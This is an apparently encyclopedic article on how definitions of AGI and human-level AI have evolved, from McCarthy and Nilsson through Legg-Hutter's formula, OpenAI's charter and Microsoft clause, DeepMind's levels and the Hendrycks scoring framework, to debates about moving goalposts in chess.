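# How the definitions of AGI and human-level AI have changed since the 2000s

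## Human-level AI and AGI before ChatGPT

"Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are names for a goal of computer science, a machine with roughly a person's range of abilities. Human-level AI, the older name, means AI that can do what humans can do about as well as they do it. AGI means AI that can do more than a few kinds of task, but researchers have never agreed on how broad or how good it must be. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a small set of tasks, as a chess program is. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people used the term "AGI", and many of those who did were complaining that their field had stopped trying to build it.

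### The founders' aim and the turn to narrow AI

The founders of AI put no limit on the kinds of ability they hoped to reproduce. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten researchers to spend two months at Dartmouth College, working from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They listed language, abstraction, self-improvement and "problems now reserved for humans", and thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

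In a draft of his Turing Award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), John McCarthy asked colleagues to return to that aim. He granted that work on chess and theorem proving had been worthwhile, then called for "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". His phrase contains the three words of "artificial general intelligence" in a different order. He was also asking for two separate things, that the machine be general and that the range of problems be defined by what humans can do.

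In the 1980s, most of the field turned to expert systems, which applied AI to narrow domains such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting (*The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, American Scientist). Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and one of the field's early leaders, described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" with highly specialized competence in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He believed then that a swing back was beginning, but in his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he was still asking why so little work aimed at human-level AI.

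Narrow programs were often very good at their tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and in 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy*. But *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Moving Watson's technology to insurance or call-center work would also take reprogramming, and people would have to score a good deal of data. The paper compared this to performing brain surgery on a person every time a new sort of task came up.

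### McCarthy and the common sense informatic situation

McCarthy complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI* (1996, republished 2007) that slow progress had led many researchers to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI altogether. Their definitions left humans to decide what matters to a problem, which a human-level program would have to do for itself.

McCarthy distinguished two "informatic situations", meaning roughly what a reasoner knows and what it has to take into account. In a *bounded* informatic situation, a person decides beforehand which phenomena count. In celestial mechanics, for example, astronomers compute orbits from Newtonian gravity and leave out the gas that escapes from a comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to write a new theory. Adding probabilities does not remove the bound, because someone still has to list the possibilities the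 program is unsure about. McCarthy believed that almost all experimental work in AI up to then was bounded in this way. Thinking humans, by contrast, are in the *common sense* informatic situation, where their facts are incomplete and nothing fixes in advance which facts could be relevant.

His example comes from an article about grading physics exams. Students are asked to find the height of a building using a barometer, and the expected answer is to calculate it from the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A student could even ignore the barometer, count the stories and multiply by ten feet. A program that graded these answers would need to know about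 roofs, shadows, string and janitors as well as the law of falling bodies, and nobody could write down the relevant knowledge in advance.

People often work within bounds. The student who gives the expected answer, for example, has inferred that the barometer is there to measure pressure. McCarthy wanted a machine that could set such bounds itself and change them later. This requires nonmonotonic reasoning, which can withdraw a conclusion when more information comes in.

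This definition is unusual because it describes a kind of situation and gives no score or threshold. McCarthy argued in the same paper that some concepts are inherently approximate and that trying to define them precisely is a waste of time. For example, there is no fact of the matter about whether certain rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is still true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953. He did not apply this argument to "human-level AI", but he used the phrase in the same way, since he could say which programs clearly fell short without saying exactly where human level began.

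### Nilsson's employment test

In his 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, with an "employment test". According to the extract in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, to pass, an AI must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. This is an operational definition, meaning that it specifies which observable result would settle whether the term applies.

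Nilsson took sample jobs for his test for human-level AI from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor, so the test covers manual work and care as well as desk work. Nilsson expected even colleagues who shared his goal to protest that this was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

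One difficulty is that jobs can disappear for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as buggy-whip making did. Nilsson therefore changed the test partway through his article, as Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed out in *What is AGI?* (2013). Under the revised test, a job counts if people have the capability to automate it, even if no employer has done so.

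Muehlhauser also noted that this standard is higher than the name "human level" suggests. He imagined a vocational exam for each economically important job and doubted that any single human could pass a long list of them. An individual human therefore fails Nilsson's employment test, because it measures AI against the whole workforce.

The scoring doesn't require generality either. A thousand separate programs, each built for one job, would raise the fraction as much as one program that had learned a thousand jobs. Nilsson disliked the first approach. In a passage that Adams and colleagues adopted as their own goal, he argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of thousands of human jobs. But this was his advice on how to reach the goal, not a requirement of the test. Later definitions based on paid work, including the one in OpenAI's charter, raise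 the same question of whether a collection of specialized programs would count.

### Where the name "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He wrote it to warn that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence.

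Gubrud cared whether the systems could "replace human brains" in running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence data or planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious or modeled on the brain. He focused on replacement for a strategic reason. People limit the scale of arms production because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, and a general substitute for them would remove that limit. He also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. Even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably outdo people from the start, because it would work without breaks and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

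The paper had little effect on vocabulary. The term spread through a book, and a common account has it that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg wrote that book together. They did not. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of chapters by different researchers, and Legg supplied the title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 the two editors were struggling to name a volume on AI with broad capabilities. He emailed friends for ideas, and Legg, who had earlier worked for him, suggested the phrase. Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (He gives the book's year as 2005, but it bears the date 2007.)

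The provisional title of Goertzel and Pennachin's book had been "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial because it implies that everyone else's AI is fake. Another existing term was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used for roughly what Goertzel now calls AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with it. First, its natural opposite is "weak AI", a needlessly insulting name for a system like Deep Blue, which plays chess well. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis, named by John Searle, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. A person can reject that thesis and still expect a machine to do everything a human can do.

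Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, described AGI as a program that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Worries and feelings do not appear in the more careful list that comes later in the chapter. There they drew on psychology and concluded that a system roughly emulating human general intelligence should have five abilities:

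- It can solve general problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense in which a human can.
- It can, most probably, solve problems in some particular domains and contexts with special efficiency.
- It can use its general and its specialized abilities together.
- It can learn from its environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems.
- It gets better at new types of problem as it gains experience of them.

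Two of the five concern learning, and none sets a level of performance. A slow student could satisfy all of them.

Adding "at human level" to the list would still have left the standard unclear. Goertzel describes the book's subject as AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond", so matching people was only part of the goal. People are also hard to use as a standard because their abilities are very uneven. Human intelligence is "not all that general", in the chapter's words, because much of it serves vision, movement and social life, which mattered in human evolution. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. A machine with a different mix of abilities could be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, so no single level would describe it.

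Goertzel conceded that the word "general" has a weakness too. No real system will ever be totally general, and some are just more general than others, so the word sets no threshold for how general a system must be. The older term, "human-level AI", also stayed in use. A 2012 paper by Adams, Goertzel and others combined the two terms in its title as "human-level artificial general intelligence".

### Legg and Hutter's measure

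Legg, meanwhile, was trying to define intelligence with no human in the definition at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had given and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned each part of that phrase into mathematics. The result is a single number for any agent:

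Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols stand for the following.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A game, a puzzle or an exam can all take this form.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
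- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next, although a polynomial that also fits gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward the use of Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same.

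A toy case with invented numbers shows how the sum behaves. Suppose that only two environments exist, a simple one with K = 2 and a complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An all-rounder expects a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one:

0.8 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/32 = 0.2125

A specialist expects only 0.3 in the simple environment but a perfect 1.0 in the complex one:

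0.3 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.10625

The all-rounder scores twice as high. Legg and Hutter similarly ranked Deep Blue below a trivial learning program, because Deep Blue is superb in one fairly complex environment, chess, and useless in nearly all others. The learning program records which actions were rewarded after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

This result depends largely on the weights. If the two environments counted equally, the specialist would lead by an average of 0.65 to 0.60. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. On this view, one could keep the informal definition and drop the equation.

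Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because doing so requires K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop with the right output. Legg and Hutter accepted this. They wrote that they were offering a definition, which practical tests could approximate later, for example by trying an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and found that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

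The equation does not refer to humans. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, whereas Υ is an absolute number, and Legg and Hutter called it "in no way anthropocentric". The scale therefore has no mark for "human level", and nobody could add one without first measuring a person. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialized for human senses. The measure is still somewhat arbitrary, because K depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. Choosing a different one can reverse the order of two agents, and Legg and Hutter knew of no elegant way to prevent this.

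Legg and Hutter also disagreed with Goertzel and others about efficiency. Goertzel liked to define general intelligence as achieving complex goals "using limited computational resources", as MIRI quotes him. Legg and Hutter thought such a condition was either superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The agent that scores highest on their own measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run.

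### Coffee and college

An uncomputable number was little help in judging whether a given robot had reached AGI, and Goertzel also proposed tests that a layperson could judge. The coffee test came from Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, who said in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Goertzel and colleagues made this a criterion in 2012. The robot must enter an average American home, find the machine and the coffee, and work out what the buttons do. In the robot college student test, which Goertzel described the same year, a robot must enroll at a human university, attend classes as the other students do and earn a degree.

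In MIRI's post, Muehlhauser arranged four tests by apparent difficulty, starting with the Turing test, followed by the coffee test, the college test, and Nilsson's employment test, which he favored. The order was a guess, and he warned readers about such guesses. Leading researchers had once thought that chess at the highest level would take them close to the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue won without bringing them close to it. The coffee test is an odd way to define general intelligence because making coffee is one chore. Foresight Institute noted that it is only part of housekeeping, which is a single entry on Nilsson's list. Passing the coffee test is evidence of generality only if a machine built for kitchens couldn't pass it.

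The same doubt applies to every test of this sort, because matching humans, being general and doing paid work are different achievements. Researchers at the time already had examples of one without another. Deep Blue matched the best human at chess but was not general. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping program was more general than Deep Blue but could not have done a paid job. A thousand programs that each did one job could together pass Nilsson's test, though none of them would be general. A robot could also earn a degree in the same classes as human students before doing any paid work.

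## Definitions used by AI companies and researchers since ChatGPT

In its 2018 charter, written four years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition concerns paid work.

Each part of that phrase is open to interpretation. "Highly autonomous" excludes software that works well only while a person directs every step, but OpenAI sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it is unclear whether a system that works alone for a day and then needs someone to check the result would qualify. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand specialized programs could perhaps pass together, as they could on Nilsson's test. "Outperform humans" sets a higher standard than Nilsson's, which required only acceptable work, but the humans could be average workers or the best in each field.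 "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks or wages. A machine that did 60 percent of the tasks in every occupation would pass if OpenAI counts tasks and fail if it counts whole occupations.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, noted that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. This suggests that OpenAI did not mean physical work by "economically valuable work", although the phrase seems to include jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The paper approved of judging a system by its results rather than by how it works inside, but raised two objections to defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, so a law against AI doctors could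 delay "AGI" without changing what any machine can do.

OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", on a web page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This definition leaves out autonomy and work.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter does not specify who would estimate that chance.

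### AGI in the Microsoft agreements

Who decides what counts as AGI became a commercial question in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI announced then that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft was far behind on AI and signed anyway.

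A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. The companies did not publish the agreement, but The Information described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder reported in *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* that the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

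The Decoder wrote that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That treats the $100 billion as money already earned, but the quoted wording requires only the ability to earn it. Applying the test would therefore have meant forecasting a new system's profits, which made the figure less objective than it looked. Profit also depends on competition, so a mediocre system with no rivals could earn $100 billion, while a brilliant one might never do so if other companies gave away something similar.

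In October 2025 the two companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Other terms still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
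- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The Reuters article *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put the revenue share at about 20 percent and predicted a dispute. It compared the deal with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms in early bonds led to long lawsuits. Issuers then switched to triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named place, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for AGI.

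In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the condition. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not use the term AGI, but both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

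### How survey wording changes the forecast

Researchers who survey AI experts need a definition for which respondents can estimate a date. Many use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that shows how much the exact wording matters. The survey used two versions of a question asking people who had published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform humans at everything.

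One version of the survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which was the survey's definition of HLMI. The other version, which went to 774 people, asked about occupations. It defined an occupation as "fully automatable" once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when this was true of all occupations. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

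The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attributed the later date to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would be *automatable*, which concerns only capability. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and treated it as a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same thing is described in different words. The second group had also just been asked about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

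*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of 352 researchers, found a similar gap, with full automation forecast much later than HLMI.

The meaning of the abbreviation HLMI has also changed between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the H stood for "human-level". Machines had to be "collectively able" to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Many specialized programs could therefore meet the definition together, and the 90 percent threshold is lower than a requirement to do every task.

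None of these dates is a current forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimate for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation 48 years earlier. Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that experts with the same definition and the same data still reached very different conclusions.

### DeepMind's levels

Definitions based on work consider both how many things a machine can do and how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) could barely write but could attempt almost any task. Morris and colleagues separated the two measures in a grid, with generality (narrow or general) on one axis and performance, in levels from 0 (no AI) to 5, on the other.

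| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
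| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. It is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was already "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed it as "Emerging AGI". A system must be able to learn new skills, but it does not have to perform physical tasks. It also does not have to be deployed, which avoids the problem with the charter's "economically valuable work".

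The grid lets people disagree about where AGI begins and still agree about what a system can do. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" matched most earlier definitions, while OpenAI's charter was closer to "Exceptional AGI", the 99th percentile. Their placement of the charter is debatable, because a machine slightly better than the typical worker at most jobs would arguably meet the charter's wording but fall far below the 99th percentile.

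Morris and colleagues described their placements of systems in the grid as approximate and said that classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. Without one, whether a system could do "most cognitive tasks" depended on who chose the tasks.

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg divided general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They proposed testing a system on tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and seeing where the system fell in the human range.

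This changes the comparison group from adults who have the skill in question, the standard in 2023, to a representative sample that includes people who lack it. The same performance could therefore earn a higher percentile. Many of the tests did not exist yet, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework together with a public competition to build them.

### Ten abilities and one score

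*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

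| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
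| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

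Hendrycks and colleagues said that they were measuring "human-level AI", not "economy-level AI". Their definition compares an AI with one educated person rather than with the combined skills of a workforce, so it avoids Muehlhauser's objection that no individual could pass Nilsson's test. The score leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict how many jobs AI will take. Anyone can run the tests by hand, so no company or panel has final authority over the result.

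The total hides how uneven the results are. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. An invented example shows what averaging does to such a profile. Suppose that a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The plain average is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

With the plain average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. With the geometric mean, a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero. That is sensible if the abilities depend on each other, as they do for an assistant that reasons brilliantly but forgets every instruction overnight. But small changes near zero have a large effect on the geometric mean. If nine abilities score 100 and the tenth improves from 0 to 1, the plain average rises from 90 to 90.1, while the geometric mean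 rises from 0 to about 63. The geometric mean would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, hiding the progress between them.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the plain average for the score but required 100 for AGI, so strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. A blind professor would lose points for visual processing and fall short of 100, despite clearly having general intelligence.

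*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, but argues that researchers should disclose their own decisions in adapting the tests, weighting them and setting a pass mark.

### Replacing the term

Some people have abandoned the term "AGI". In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial capable intelligence" for AI that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the real world. His test was to give a system $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked the emphasis on real tasks but warned that a system aiming only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

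Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred the term "powerful AI" in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought "AGI" had become too associated with science fiction and hype. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it in different ways. Altman has since talked more about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to Reuters, one of his examples is a system that does the job of US president better than a person. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (Heise, 2026) describes them as placing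 less emphasis on AGI, although they still mention "other AGI efforts".

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, offer a more thorough rejection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are not general at all. People call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because they compare him with other people, but ordinary chess programs play far better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

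Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This is practical because evaluators can time learning without listing everything that a system should already know. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are "important", which is no easier than deciding which work is "economically valuable". Goldfeder and colleagues fault the definition in OpenAI's charter because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but "anything important" has the same problem.

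Companies that change the name can still be accused of choosing definitions to suit themselves. Siegler, a technology columnist, calls AGI a marketing term, and the Microsoft agreements give some support to that suspicion. While OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were due to end at AGI, a low threshold favored OpenAI and a high one favored Microsoft. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, far short of "most economically valuable work". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such declarations as benchmark hacking and said the real test was the world economy growing at 10 percent.

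The charge does not fit every case. OpenAI wrote its charter a year before Microsoft invested, and DeepMind's researchers put Google's own Bard and Gemini on the same low level as ChatGPT. Having several definitions is also defensible, because people use them for different purposes and a system may meet one definition before another. An investor wants to know when a system can earn money, a safety regulator when it becomes dangerous, and a psychologist which abilities it lacks.

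That defense justifies having several thresholds, but it doesn't justify giving them all the same name or letting a company with money at stake decide when it has crossed its own. OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the second point in October 2025, when they agreed to have a panel verify any claim of reaching AGI. Six months later, they tied the payments to a date and a cap instead, which made the panel unnecessary.

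## The AI effect and moving goalposts

AI researchers complain that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, which they call the AI effect. This complaint is older than critics' accusation that AI companies choose definitions of AGI that they can meet. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics answered "That's not thinking" (quoted by the technology blog Daring Fireball, 2016).

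The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his CV, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and says his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version could be true without anyone being biased, because researchers naturally move on from problems they have solved. Tesler was describing people who believe that intelligence makes humans unique and therefore have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do.

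Moving the goalposts is a broader charge. It means changing the standard for success after the result is known, in either direction, and people use it for at least three different things:

- Someone denies that a task needed intelligence because a machine has now done it. This is the AI effect.
- Someone drops a test because a machine passed it without having the ability that the test was meant to detect.
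- Someone changes what the word means, for example by using "AGI" for a machine that outdoes every human when it used to mean one that matches a typical human.

Dropping a test can be good science. A doctor who finds that healthy people also test positive for a disease will look for a better test without changing the definition of the disease. Knowing what people promised beforehand helps to tell whether they have replaced a flawed test or changed their definition.

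### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They cautioned that there might be a "trick", a device that was to chess what the wheel is to the human leg. It would be very effective and perhaps very simple, but it would not help explain how people think. They saw no such device in sight. The statistician I. J. Good was less cautious in 1976, writing that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence.

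Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a more specific forecast that Hofstadter made in 1979. He predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would be generally intelligent and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the New York Times, in a story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't."

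Hofstadter had little choice but to revise his view of chess, even though the revision looks like a clear example of the AI effect from the man who made Tesler's remark famous. He had predicted that only a general intelligence could play this well, and Deep Blue was clearly not one. As Davis pointed out, it could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter admitted that his prediction was wrong and that chess does not need general intelligence. It is less clear that he was entitled to conclude from this that chess does not need thought.

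Simon kept to his original standard. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1996 he conceded that he had underrated brute force. He still said that Deep Blue was thinking, because it also recognized useless moves and discarded them, as human players do. He did not dismiss its brute force as the "trick" of 1958. The philosopher John Searle also kept to his standard. He thought that human intelligence required consciousness, so no chess result could have changed his mind.

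After Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch, McDermott (1997), a computer scientist, argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine's narrowness was a good reason to call it unintelligent. It could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. Many commentators instead called it unintelligent because it only searched through moves "blindly", but McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that single neurons are just as blind. The objection to blind search would therefore rule out every possible machine and the human brain, while a broader machine could overcome the objection about narrowness.

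McCarthy valued chess for what it could teach researchers, and liked to compare it to the fruit flies that geneticists study. But he complained that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", as quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*. By that account, Deep Blue was close to the wheel that Newell, Shaw and Simon had warned about.

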